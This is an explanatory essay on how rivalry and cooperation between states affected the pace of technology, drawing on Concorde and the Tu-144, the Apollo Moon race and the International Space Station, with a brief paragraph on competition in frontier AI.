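# How cooperation and rivalry between states change the pace of AI, energy and space development

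## What rivalry and cooperation can do to the speed of a technology

Governments affect how fast new technologies arrive by paying for research, buying early products, setting rules, and deciding what foreigners may see or buy. Other states often influence those decisions. Rivalry is a state's effort to get ahead of another state in a technology, or to hold that state back. Cooperation is any arrangement in which states share work, costs or knowledge, or agree on limits to a technology, from open trade to a joint laboratory. A race is a rivalry in which the order of arrival seems to matter so much that each side gives something up to be first.

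Scholars disagree about whether rivalry or cooperation produces faster progress. Some hold that governments would not back new technology without fear of other states. Others think rivalry cuts researchers off from one another and steers money to the wrong projects. The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things.

### Three senses of pace

The pace of a technology can mean how soon it reaches a first milestone, such as a first flight. It can also mean how much the technology improves year after year, or how quickly people, companies and countries adopt it.

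Supersonic airliners show that reaching a milestone first need not lead to lasting use, wide adoption or further progress. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before its British-French rival, Concorde. But it made only 55 passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service in 1978. Concorde had carried more than two million passengers by the late 1990s, according to *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), a history based on British Cabinet papers. Neither aircraft was widely adopted. Britain and France built 16 production Concordes, and only their own national airlines flew them. The aviation industry of the 1960s expected a larger and faster successor, but none followed in the twentieth century.

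### How rivalry acts

Rivalry's most visible effect is on money and political attention. In 1952 the US National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research, had a budget of $3.5 million, and leading members of Congress distrusted its education work as a federal takeover of local schools. In 1955 the foundation published a detailed study of how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training, and Congress gave it $40 million. *Tech-Politik*, a study of earlier technology contests by the think tank CSIS, credits the comparison with the Soviet Union with changing legislators' minds. The sums grew far larger during the race to the Moon, when NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966.

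Rivals also keep secrets and block exchange. Tupolev, the Tu-144's designer, could not get permission to buy the electronic engine controls that Concorde used, because they could also be used in military aircraft. Legal limits like this on selling another country a technology, or access to it, are called export controls.

The best measurement of the effects of blocked scientific exchange comes from the First World War, which split scientists into two camps. Allied scientists then prolonged the split by boycotting their German and Austrian colleagues. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) traced citations in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall in the same way,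 so scientists probably left out the newer papers because they had not seen them, rather than because they refused to cite them.

Scientific output also fell. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers relative to the biologists. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. A world war followed by a boycott cuts scientists off much more completely than most peacetime rivalries do, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical effect.

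A rival can also change what a state decides to build, which is often called distortion. In November 1962 a British Cabinet committee doubted that a supersonic airliner could cover its costs, but feared that Britain would be leaving the market for large passenger aircraft if it stayed out while America, and perhaps Russia and France, went ahead. The Cabinet approved the project that month. Some participants later told Owen that the perceived need to stay ahead of a planned American design had led to hasty decisions.

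Haste can reduce safety margins. A 1963 Soviet decree called for the Tu-144, a supersonic airliner, to fly in 1968, and it flew on the last day of that year. The makers of Concorde, its British-French rival, delayed their first flight from February 1968 to March 1969 while they tested components and fixed problems. In 1976, when the Tu-144 was already carrying mail, an airframe cracked in a ground test at 70% of the load it was designed to bear. Rivalry was not the only reason for the hurry, since Soviet officials also timed the first passenger service to the 60th anniversary of the revolution.

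### Duplication, with numbers

Rivals that do not share their work often duplicate it. This wastes some effort, but it also provides insurance in case one attempt fails.

Suppose two states each run a programme to build the same device, and each programme has a 50% chance of success. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If both would fail for the same reason, such as a material that nobody knows how to make, the second programme adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. A single pooled programme, with the best people and equipment of both states, might have a 65% chance, which is better than two programmes with the same weakness but worse than two independent ones.

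In most real cases, the outcomes of the two programmes are partly linked. If there is a 40% chance that they succeed or fail together and a 60% chance that their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 75% = 65%. Pooling gives the same odds at this level of overlap, better odds if the overlap is greater, and worse odds if it is smaller.

The overlap was large for supersonic airliners. Three programmes ran in parallel until the United States dropped its own in 1971. All three faced the problems of the sonic boom and heavy fuel use, and a fourth would have too. Fuel made up half of Concorde's gross weight, while passengers and cargo made up about 6%.

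A second programme costs money that could have gone into improving the first. Two separate attempts give a 75% chance that at least one state succeeds, but each state's own chance is still 50%. A government that expects no benefit from its rival's success therefore does better by pooling its efforts with the rival, which gives it a 65% chance, even when two separate attempts would serve the world better. This assumes that both partners can use the result and that neither cares much about having it alone.

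### How cooperation acts

Almost every effect of cooperation appears in Concorde's records. Peter Thorneycroft, Britain's aviation minister, told colleagues in 1962 that the project was too big and risky for Britain alone, and that a partner would share the cost and enlarge the market. The treaty with France split work, spending and sales income equally. That helped, but each country's share still grew with the total public cost, which was estimated at no more than £170 million in 1962 and ended at more than £1,700 million.

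The partners also pooled knowledge. Researchers in both countries had concluded that the design depended on a slender triangular wing, and Britain had given the French government its main technical report in confidence. French companies then did more of the work on the airframe, while British companies led the work on the engines.

Joint decisions took time. Britain wanted an aircraft that could cross the Atlantic and France wanted a medium-range one, so they started work on both. By 1966 they had abandoned the medium-range version, and Owen judges that this change added years to the programme. Committees of officials and companies from the two countries managed the work, which caused further delay.

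The broader evidence does not show that cooperation is always slow. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no sign that adding partner countries lengthened development times in European defence and aerospace projects, though its sample was small. Large British defence projects from 1999 to 2013 ran an average of 22 months late when they were purely national and 17 months late when they involved other countries. The international group includes equipment bought ready-made, which tends to arrive on time, so the two kinds of project probably performed about equally badly.

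A partner whose consent is required can block a project's cancellation as well as changes to it. The British government that took office in October 1964 wanted to drop Concorde, but found that its agreement with France had the force of an international treaty, so withdrawing could bring heavy penalties. *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the British-French dealings, recounts that ministers heard cancelling would probably cost even more than continuing. The treaty had no break clause, as a minister confirmed to Parliament in 1973 (Hansard). In January 1965 the government announced that it would stand by its obligations. Such protection is valuable when a sound project meets a short-term budget crisis, but here it preserved an aircraft that airlines did not want.

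### States and firms

Rivalry between states differs from competition between companies, even when both push the same technology. A state can keep funding a technology for prestige or security, while a company that builds something nobody buys eventually runs out of money. States can also use tools that companies lack, such as secrecy laws and export controls.

Both forces affected Concorde, often in opposite directions. The British state wanted a strong aircraft industry, but its national airline, BOAC, wanted profitable aircraft and was reluctant to commit. Elsewhere, commercial pressure had led 16 airlines to reserve 74 places in the delivery queue by 1967. The reservations were not binding, and the airlines' interest collapsed after Pan American declined to buy in January 1973.

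In AI, rivalry between states is harder to separate from competition between companies, because private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American developers compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, so an American company may rush to release a new model for reasons that have little to do with China. States still have strong influence over the computing power companies need to train and run these models, meaning the amount of calculation their chips can perform, because governments can restrict chip sales. Some people in companies and governments also see superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, as a finish line. That belief can turn ordinary competition between firms or states into a race.

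### What would have happened otherwise

It is hard to tell how much rivalry sped up a technology, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. States also tend to compete in technologies that already look promising, and politicians invoke a foreign threat to win money for plans they already had. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Congress passed a large education act. CSIS points out that officials had been preparing many of the act's student loans and science grants before the launch. The rivalry probably did more to bring the act forward than to shape its contents.

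One remedy is to compare places or groups that rivalry affected to different degrees. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) does this to estimate the space race's effect on American manufacturing. NASA did not award contracts at random, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would be misleading. The study instead matches Soviet space technologies described in declassified CIA reports to American patents from before 1958. It uses these matches to identify which industries in which counties were already equipped for a space race, then compares them with others before and after the race began. The published version found that each dollar of spending raised local output by only about $0.30, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. The comparison between biochemists and biologists works in the same way. Such designs can isolate the effect of a burst of spending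 or a break in exchange, but they cannot show what year someone would have reached the Moon without a race.

Another approach is to model a government's choice of how much to support a new technology, as Milner and Solstad do in *Technological Change and the International System*. In their model, established firms offer the government political backing to keep the technology out, while consumers offer backing to let it in. The country may later get into a dispute with another state, and it is more likely to prevail if it has adopted more technology. When power is spread more evenly among states, more disputes are close enough for technology to decide the outcome. The government then supports the technology more, partly because the firms themselves have less to gain from keeping the country backward. Such a model makes the reasoning explicit and yields a testable prediction, but its conclusion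 may not hold if its assumptions are wrong.

Records of decisions can show governments' motives. Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. It soon approved large public investment, and a leading supporter compared railways to fortifications. The military use of railways was already common knowledge, so a new discovery cannot explain the change. This is good evidence of a military motive, although people who want money for a railway have every reason to talk about defence in wartime. The Concorde papers are stronger evidence of motive because they record that ministers wanted to cancel the project but found they could not. Without the treaty, Britain would very likely have left the project in 1964 or 1965.

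### The case for rivalry and the case against

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that rivalry can spur innovation, a theory he calls "creative insecurity". New technology creates losers, who use politics to slow it down. Countries should therefore innovate more when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home, according to Georgia Tech's summary of Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. Georgia Tech also describes work by Aum and Wang, two researchers studying China, who propose "creative ambition" as a further explanation of the country's drive to innovate.

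The broadest statistical support comes from Milner and Solstad, who followed twenty technologies, from railways to telephones, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among states, using population, military strength, steel production and energy use. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, use of the technologies grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. The result held when they left out steel production and energy use, which are partly measures of technology themselves. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

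This evidence is about how technologies spread. Milner and Solstad looked for a similar link with the *invention* of the twenty technologies and did not find one, so their result lends little support to the claim that rivalry makes new technologies appear sooner.

Critics of rivalry can point to the wartime scientists, whose losses were greatest at the leading edge of research, and to the space race, whose spending produced few benefits outside the industries that received it. Supporters can fairly reply that the space programme achieved its purpose, which was to reach the Moon.

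The two bodies of evidence conflict less than slogans about rivalry and cooperation suggest. Sweden could draw on railway engineering from abroad but lacked a parliamentary majority willing to pay for railways, and a foreign threat can create such a majority. The American biochemists lacked access to other people's results, and more hostility could only make that problem worse. The effect of rivalry on a technology should therefore depend a good deal on whether it is held back by a lack of money and political will or by a lack of knowledge.

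## The race to the Moon, 1957 to 1972

The Soviet Union and the United States spent most of the 1960s racing to put a person on the Moon. Their contest began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Two Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969, and the last of six American landings was in December 1972. Engineers had a fair idea of how to make the trip before either government agreed to pay for it, so lack of money and political will delayed the project more than lack of knowledge did.

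### From Sputnik to a deadline

Sputnik was a metal sphere with a radio transmitter, about as heavy as a grown man. It alarmed Americans mostly because the type of rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Kantor and Whalley recount that the American government had known a launch was coming. But its own first attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television that December. An Army team under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun succeeded on 31 January 1958, only 84 days after the government gave it permission. The team had flown a very similar rocket in 1956.

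By 1959 NASA, the new civilian space agency, was considering plans for a crewed Moon landing, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. President Dwight Eisenhower declined to pay for one. His successor, John F. Kennedy, was hardly keener at first. When NASA's head asked for a large budget increase in March 1961, Kennedy approved a modest one, for the big rockets that a landing would eventually need. This "slow and deliberate pace" might have continued without the shocks of April, according to *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*, a history of the decision to go to the Moon.

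On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Five days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba began at the Bay of Pigs and soon collapsed. On 20 April, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (Kennedy, 1961), President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

The advisers looked for a goal for which the Soviet lead would matter little. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Dryden saw no chance that the United States would be first to orbit a laboratory for several people, but some chance that it would be first to fly a crew around the Moon. Its chances of being first to land looked better still, because a landing needed a far larger rocket than either country had. Von Braun told the vice president in a letter that the United States had "an excellent chance" of landing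 before the Soviet Union (von Braun, 1961). Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) named a landing in 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

So rivalry determined the destination as well as the budget. Dryden had also written that the United States needed an orbiting laboratory as soon as possible because it was an essential step towards the harder flights to the Moon. NASA went to the Moon without one and launched its first space station, Skylab, in 1973, after the landings had ended.

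On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing before the end of the decade and for another $7 billion to $9 billion over five years, according to the JFK Library (2020). Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed eight years and two months later.

### Paying for it

Congress agreed, and NASA's share of federal spending nearly quadrupled in four years, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*.

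| Fiscal year | NASA's share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 1.5% |

The Planetary Society estimates that the Apollo landing programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That conversion uses an index of aerospace costs, and a general price index would give a figure nearer $200 billion. Including robotic Moon probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised docking, brings the total to $28 billion before adjusting for inflation. The number of contractor employees working for NASA rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

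NASA's share began to fall three years before the landing. Some of the decline was normal, since a project of this kind spends most on design and construction, before the flights begin. But the Vietnam War was also competing for money, and public enthusiasm had cooled. By 1975, NASA's share was down to 1.0%.

The early peak in funding probably helped NASA meet the deadline. As The Planetary Society points out, Apollo had money when its engineers needed it. Few later NASA programmes did, and most fell behind their original schedules.

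### What speed cost

The deadline influenced the design of the spacecraft. NASA considered three ways of reaching the surface. The first was to fly a single large craft straight there and back, but this needed a rocket even bigger than the Saturn V that von Braun's team was designing. In the second, several smaller rockets would carry the parts of a Moon ship into Earth orbit, where crews would join or refuel them. In the third, called lunar orbit rendezvous, one Saturn V would send a mother ship and a small lander to the Moon. Two astronauts would go down in the lander, return to the mother ship and leave the lander behind.

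NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous in July 1962. Von Braun's team had preferred assembly in Earth orbit, but he accepted the lunar plan because he thought its lighter lander gave the best chance of success within the decade. The choice also left very little in space to build on. Only a capsule of less than six tonnes returned from a vehicle that weighed nearly 3,000 tonnes at launch.

Assembly in Earth orbit would have forced NASA to learn how to refuel and join large craft there, which would have helped with space stations and longer journeys. But the rockets used for it would also have been single-use, which limits the loss. Apollo's most durable equipment was on the ground. Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon since Apollo, left in April 2026 from a launch pad that NASA had built for that program.

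Both sides lost crews in 1967. On 27 January a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out in time. Investigators also found poor workmanship and weak quality control. Haste was only part of the cause, because NASA had used pure oxygen on all its earlier crewed flights without a disaster. Redesigning the capsule took until October 1968.

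The link with haste is stronger for Soyuz 1. By April 1967 the Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years. It launched Vladimir Komarov on 23 April even though all three uncrewed attempts to fly the new spacecraft had gone badly. The parachute failed the next day and Komarov died on impact. No cosmonaut flew again for 18 months, so rushing to save months had delayed both countries by more than a year.

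NASA had planned ten landings but cancelled three of them in 1970. It cancelled the first to free a Saturn V for Skylab and the other two to save money. Apollo 13 had to turn back, which left six landings. The 1973 budget proposal stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and included no further funding request for the program.

No one went back to the Moon for 53 years. Artemis II lifted off on 1 April 2026 with three Americans and a Canadian aboard (Warren, *Artemis II returns humanity to the Moon with launch on Wednesday evening*, 2026). The crew flew around the far side on 6 April and splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April (NASA, 2026). They did not land on the Moon, and NASA's schedule at the time put the next landing in 2028 at the earliest (Cutmore, *Artemis II in pictures*, 2026).

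### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union led in almost every early contest in space, but its leaders did not approve a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. The country also had no equivalent of NASA. Rival design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer, lobbied ministers and generals for their own projects.

The Soviet Union assigned the Moon landing to Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched Sputnik and Gagarin. It gave Vladimir Chelomei's bureau a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, on a different rocket. Already behind the United States, it was now paying for two lunar programmes at once. The second programme gave little protection if Korolev's rocket failed, because Chelomei's was too small for a landing.

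A quarrel over fuel also hurt the Soviet Moon program. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer, wanted to use toxic propellants that ignite on contact, but Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen for his Moon rocket, the N1. They could not agree, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's had five. Korolev died in January 1966, three years before the N1 first flew.

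To save time and money, the Soviet programme did not build a stand to test the N1's whole first stage, so its engineers could find out how the 30 engines behaved together only by launching them. The N1 flew four times, in February 1969, July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972, and failed each time before the first stage had finished firing. On the second flight, 17 days before the American landing, it fell back and destroyed its launch pad. American engineers fired the Saturn V's stages on the ground before flight, and the rocket reached orbit on all 13 of its flights.

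Soviet leaders also feared losing the race, but their money and best engineers were divided between competing design bureaus. The government stopped work on the N1 Moon rocket in 1974 and for years denied that it had been in the race. The case suggests that rivalry speeds up a programme only if the state responds with a single plan and enough money to carry it out.

The Soviet effort still affected American timing. In 1968 the American lander was running late, and the CIA thought cosmonauts might soon fly around the Moon. NASA changed its plans and sent Apollo 8 into lunar orbit that December, on the first Saturn V to carry a crew.

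### Kennedy's offers of a joint mission

In June 1961, days after committing the United States to going to the Moon, Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna and suggested that they go together. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then replied "Why not?", and finally made disarmament a condition (Smithsonian Magazine, 2025). The public did not learn of the exchange until September 1963 (The Space Review).

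Secrecy around missiles was a serious obstacle to cooperation. Soviet space rockets came from the same bureaus and factories as Soviet missiles, and in 1961 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than it implied. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father had feared that a partnership would reveal this weakness.

By 1963 Kennedy was worried about Apollo's cost. In July he still defended it in public as proof of a "capacity to dominate space", according to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of a later joint flight. In a taped conversation with NASA's head on 18 September, he complained that space had lost much of its glamour and thought another Soviet feat might revive interest. Two days later he told the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union should consider "a joint expedition to the moon" (*Murdering Apollo*, The Space Review). He asked why they should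 duplicate each other's research, construction and spending.

Soviet diplomats in the hall responded warmly. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good", as Smith reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (1963). But the Soviet government was noncommittal in public, and some historians think Khrushchev saw the offer as a ploy to open up Soviet society.

The American reaction was worse. Politicians had sold the programme as a race, which made it hard to share with the Soviet Union. Most observers took the offer as a sign that the United States could not meet its deadline or no longer wanted to pay, according to a 1963 article reprinted in Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. Congress then barred NASA from spending that year's money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

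Kennedy seems to have meant the offer. On 12 November he ordered NASA to draw up proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings, but he died ten days later. Sergei Khrushchev said that his father had by then become willing to accept, though this is a son's recollection. His father lost power in October 1964, so the offer was never properly tested. Even if both leaders had stayed in office, they would have had to overcome objections from Congress and the Soviet military.

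### What the spending did to the economy

Supporters of large public projects often argue that Apollo repaid its cost by advancing technology in general. Kantor and Whalley's study is the most careful test of that argument. It matches American patents to Soviet space technology rather than to NASA's. NASA chose technologies in which American companies were already strong and might have grown anyway. The two countries shared little trade or knowledge, so Soviet choices reflected the demands of spaceflight and the strengths of Soviet industry, and had little to do with the prospects of particular American firms.

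The two economists scored each industry in each county by how closely the scientific vocabulary of its pre-1958 patents resembled that of the CIA's reports. Industries that scored above the median count as space-capable. The 2023 version of the study covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties, with manufacturing census data from 1947 to 1992. It also includes records of payments to NASA's 100 largest contractors, which received about 90% of the agency's contract spending.

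Two industries, transport equipment and electronics, took nearly 90% of NASA's manufacturing contracts, and the study calls these the space industries. If *S* is growth in the space industries after 1958 and *N* is growth in the others, the estimate is roughly:

(*S* in space-capable places − *S* elsewhere) − (*N* where patents scored high − *N* elsewhere)

Suppose the space industries grew by 50% in space-capable places and by 20% elsewhere, a gap of 30 points. Some of that gap may exist because inventive places grow faster in general. If other industries grew by 15% in space-capable places and by 10% elsewhere, the five-point difference measures that general advantage, and subtracting it leaves 25 points as the effect of the space race. This method works only if the groups would have followed similar paths without the space race, as they did between 1947 and 1958.

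Kantor reported in *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) that the favoured industries grew by about 35% to 50% relative to other industries in employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the cost of what it buys in). Other industries in the same counties had no measurable gains, nor did neighbouring counties. Firms grew larger without becoming more productive. Larger benefits had not appeared by the early 1990s, although new technology can take decades to show its full value.

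The study estimated that each dollar spent added $0.30 to local output, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3, compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University. The 2023 version put the multiplier at 1.6, so its exact size is less reliable than the finding of no productivity gains, which appears in both versions.

The study probably misses some benefits. It leaves out NASA's spending at universities and at its own research centres, where the work was often more basic, and any gains abroad or outside manufacturing. Because it compares places within the United States, it also cannot detect an improvement that reached all of them equally. For example, Apollo's guidance computer was a major early use of integrated circuits, and the programme's orders helped manufacturers learn to make them cheaply and reliably, which could benefit any computer maker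 in the country.

Kantor believes that the race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". The history of NASA's early studies supports this view, but the statistics do not test it. They measure factory output, not when technologies became available, so they cannot show how many years earlier the landing came because of the race. They are evidence against the idea that the race sped up technology across American industry, since that should have raised productivity beyond the contractors, and even the contractors showed no such gain.

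### A slower, shared programme

Critics of the race argue that a slower programme, shared with the Soviet Union, would have gone further by now. They say it could have split the cost, avoided building two Moon rockets and developed equipment meant to last. Others usually reply that there would have been no money without a rival.

NASA's yearly shares of federal spending from 1962 to 1972 add up to 29%. At a steady 1.2%, its share in 1962, NASA would have needed about 24 years, until the mid-1980s, to reach the same total. Federal spending grew faster than prices, so a fixed share would have bought more over time, which makes the early 1980s a better rough estimate. A landing around then, followed by steady flights, would have come about a decade later than Apollo's but might have put people on the Moon more often.

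That sum assumes that Congress would have kept paying for a slower programme through many more budgets and elections, and the record after 1972 gives reason to doubt it. NASA still received around 1% of federal spending for most of the next quarter-century, but the money went to the Space Shuttle and then to a space station, and no crew left Earth orbit. In 2005 Congress told NASA to return to the Moon under a programme called Constellation, as Warren recounts. President Barack Obama cancelled it in 2010, when it was behind schedule and short of money.

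A partnership with the Soviet Union might have protected the Apollo programme, as Britain's treaty with France protected Concorde. But it would have required the Soviet government to open its rocket factories and the American Congress to pay for a flight that neither country would win, and in 1963 neither was willing. The two countries did agree on a joint mission in May 1972, and an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in orbit in July 1975, after the race that had produced both spacecraft was over.

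The race therefore probably brought the first landing forward by ten years or more. It is much less likely to have prevented a lasting presence on the Moon. Kennedy had been unwilling to fund even one landing before Gagarin's flight, and no American government paid for another for half a century after Apollo.

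## The International Space Station

The International Space Station is a laboratory about 400 kilometres above the Earth, and crews have lived in it continuously since November 2000. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and eleven European countries run it together. It grew out of an American Cold War project, and NASA made Russia a partner only in 1993, so there are two official plans for the station from that year, one with Russia as a full partner and one with Russia only as a supplier.

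### Space Station Freedom

President Ronald Reagan announced the project in January 1984 and invited friendly countries to join. Canada, Japan and several European countries did. The Soviet Union had been flying space stations since 1971, but Congress saw no race and was much less willing to pay than it had been for Apollo. NASA received less than it asked for and redesigned the station, by then called Freedom, several times. The station's proposed cost was originally $8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station to Cost $94 Billion, GAO Says*. By 1993 NASA had received about $10 billion for the station and had put no part of it in orbit, although Apollo had reached the Moon in less time.

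In March 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered another redesign of the station. On 23 June the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending the project, voting 216 to 215 on whether to authorise it. Lawmakers attributed the close vote to the mood for budget cuts and the arrival of more than 100 new members, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. Five days later the House voted on funding and kept the station by 220 to 196, a wider margin than expected, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993). The station was still at risk. That October Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator already under construction in Texas.

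### Why Russia joined

Alpha, the station design produced in the summer of 1993, already included Russian equipment. NASA planned to buy a propulsion module, docking systems, and Soyuz capsules to serve as lifeboats. In September the two governments agreed to go further, and by November their space agencies had a plan to make Russia a full partner, which would pay for its own modules and get a share of the station's use.

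The United States brought Russia into the space station programme mainly for political reasons. The Soviet collapse had left many rocket specialists short of work. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned that they might look for jobs abroad, where their skills could help to spread weapons of mass destruction. The United States had also pressed Russia not to pass rocket-engine technology to India, and Russia agreed in July 1993. NASA then signed a $400 million contract with the Russian Space Agency, mostly for work on Russia's existing station, Mir, where seven American astronauts lived between 1995 and 1998. By contrast, neither country needed the other after the Apollo-Soyuz docking of 1975, and no joint programme followed.

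NASA told Congress that the partnership would also save time and money. The station would be complete in June 2002, 15 months sooner than Alpha, and would cost $17.4 billion from 1994 onwards instead of $19.4 billion. It would house six people instead of four. Two had to look after the station in either case, so the number free to do research would double from two to four.

Most of the promised $2 billion in savings was an accounting effect. NASA expected to save $1.6 billion by finishing early, because it would stop counting the station's running costs as construction costs 15 months sooner. It could afford to finish early only if Russian hardware freed up money elsewhere in the budget.

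The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that Russian participation in the station would not save money overall. GAO's *Space Station* (1994) put the savings at $0.5 billion and the added costs at $0.9 billion. Russia had agreed to contribute less than NASA had assumed. For example, it would supply lifeboats only until assembly was complete. GAO also counted $1.4 billion in added costs elsewhere in NASA's budget, about half of it for two more Shuttle flights at $373 million each. NASA objected that an extra flight cost only about $40 million in fuel and other consumables. Using NASA's figure reduces the $1.4 billion to about $0.7 billion, but Russian participation still adds to the total cost.

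The partnership also changed the station's orbit. Russia launches its crews from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which is much further north than Florida, and a rocket cannot easily reach an orbit tilted less than the latitude of its launch site. NASA therefore raised the planned tilt from 28.8 to 51.6 degrees. This cut the Shuttle's payload by about 13,000 pounds (six tonnes) per flight and its daily launch window from 50 minutes to five.

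### What the partners delivered

The first module, Zarya, reached orbit in November 1998. A Russian company built it with American money. The next essential Russian part was the service module, Zvezda, which had the crew's living quarters and the engines that maintain the station's orbit. Russia was supposed to pay for Zvezda itself, but its government did not have the money.

The station's partners mostly contribute finished parts and services instead of cash, so governments don't have to send money abroad. This arrangement is called in-kind contribution, and the fusion project ITER also uses it. But if one partner runs short of money, its part is late, and the others cannot simply buy the same part elsewhere. In June 1997, GAO told Congress that NASA was delaying modules that had to fly before Zvezda and building a temporary substitute for it. Zvezda did not launch until July 2000.

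By then, NASA had budgeted heavily against further failures. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) put the cost of this protection at about $1.2 billion, including $261 million for the substitute module and changes to Zarya, and about $730 million to enable the United States to raise the station's orbit and deliver cargo. NASA also paid the Russian Space Agency $60 million in 1998 for storage space and 4,000 hours of cosmonauts' working time, and planned to pay another $100 million in 1999. To cover some of these costs, it took $110 million from the station's research budget. NASA never flew the substitute module or the American propulsion module.

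American contractors also had problems. Boeing, which led construction, expected to overspend by $986 million. Costs outside Boeing's contract had risen by $3.9 billion since 1994. Russian problems accounted for $1.2 billion of that, a little under a third. Russia's true share was probably larger, because much of the rest came from delays, some of which Russia had caused.

*Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) shows that the final result was far worse than either plan.

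| | Alpha plan, Russia as supplier | Plan with Russia as partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Shuttle assembly flight | September 1998 | December 1997 | December 1998 |
| First crew to stay between Shuttle visits | 2003 | 1998 | November 2000 |
| Assembly complete | September 2003 | June 2002 | July 2011 |
| NASA's cost from 1994 to completion | $19.4 billion | $17.4 billion | $43.7 billion by 2013, including operations |

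The costs in the table are not quite comparable, because the $43.7 billion includes more than a decade of running an occupied station. The table leaves out Shuttle flights because the plans did. With 37 Shuttle flights included, the total by 2013 was $74.4 billion. By 2022 it was about $118 billion, including $11 billion for Freedom, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). These figures are not adjusted for inflation and exclude the partners' own spending.

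The second row of the table shows the partnership's best result. Even after Russia's delays, a crew began living on the station about three years before Alpha's planners had expected to have a permanent crew. Alpha would very likely have been delayed too.

### A second way to reach the station

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. It had not been to the station, but NASA suspended Shuttle flights to the station for more than two years. The three people then living on the station came home in a Russian Soyuz capsule. During the suspension, Soyuz capsules kept the station occupied by crews of two instead of three, and Russia's uncrewed Progress ships brought supplies.

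Russia could keep the station running, but construction stopped and the schedule slipped because only the Shuttle could carry the large remaining parts. One section of the frame, with two of the solar arrays attached, stayed in its temporary position until October 2007.

This rescue depended on the change of orbit that had so greatly reduced how much the Shuttle could lift. Soyuz capsules launched from Baikonur could not in practice have reached Alpha's orbit. If NASA had kept Russia as a supplier and built Alpha as planned, it would have owned Soyuz lifeboats but had no Russian rocket able to bring up new crews.

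After the Shuttle retired in July 2011, Soyuz was the only way for crews to reach the station for nine years. NASA paid Russia $70.7 million for each seat on flights in 2016. When SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying crews in 2020, the station again had two independent systems, and this time both countries have benefited. In November 2025 a service platform collapsed at the Baikonur pad from which Russia launches to the station. Wall's *Russia launches Progress 97 cargo ship to the International Space Station* reports that repairs took about three months and delayed a series of flights. American spacecraft kept flying, and they could serve as a backup because they had little technology in common with Russia's.

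### After the invasion of Ukraine

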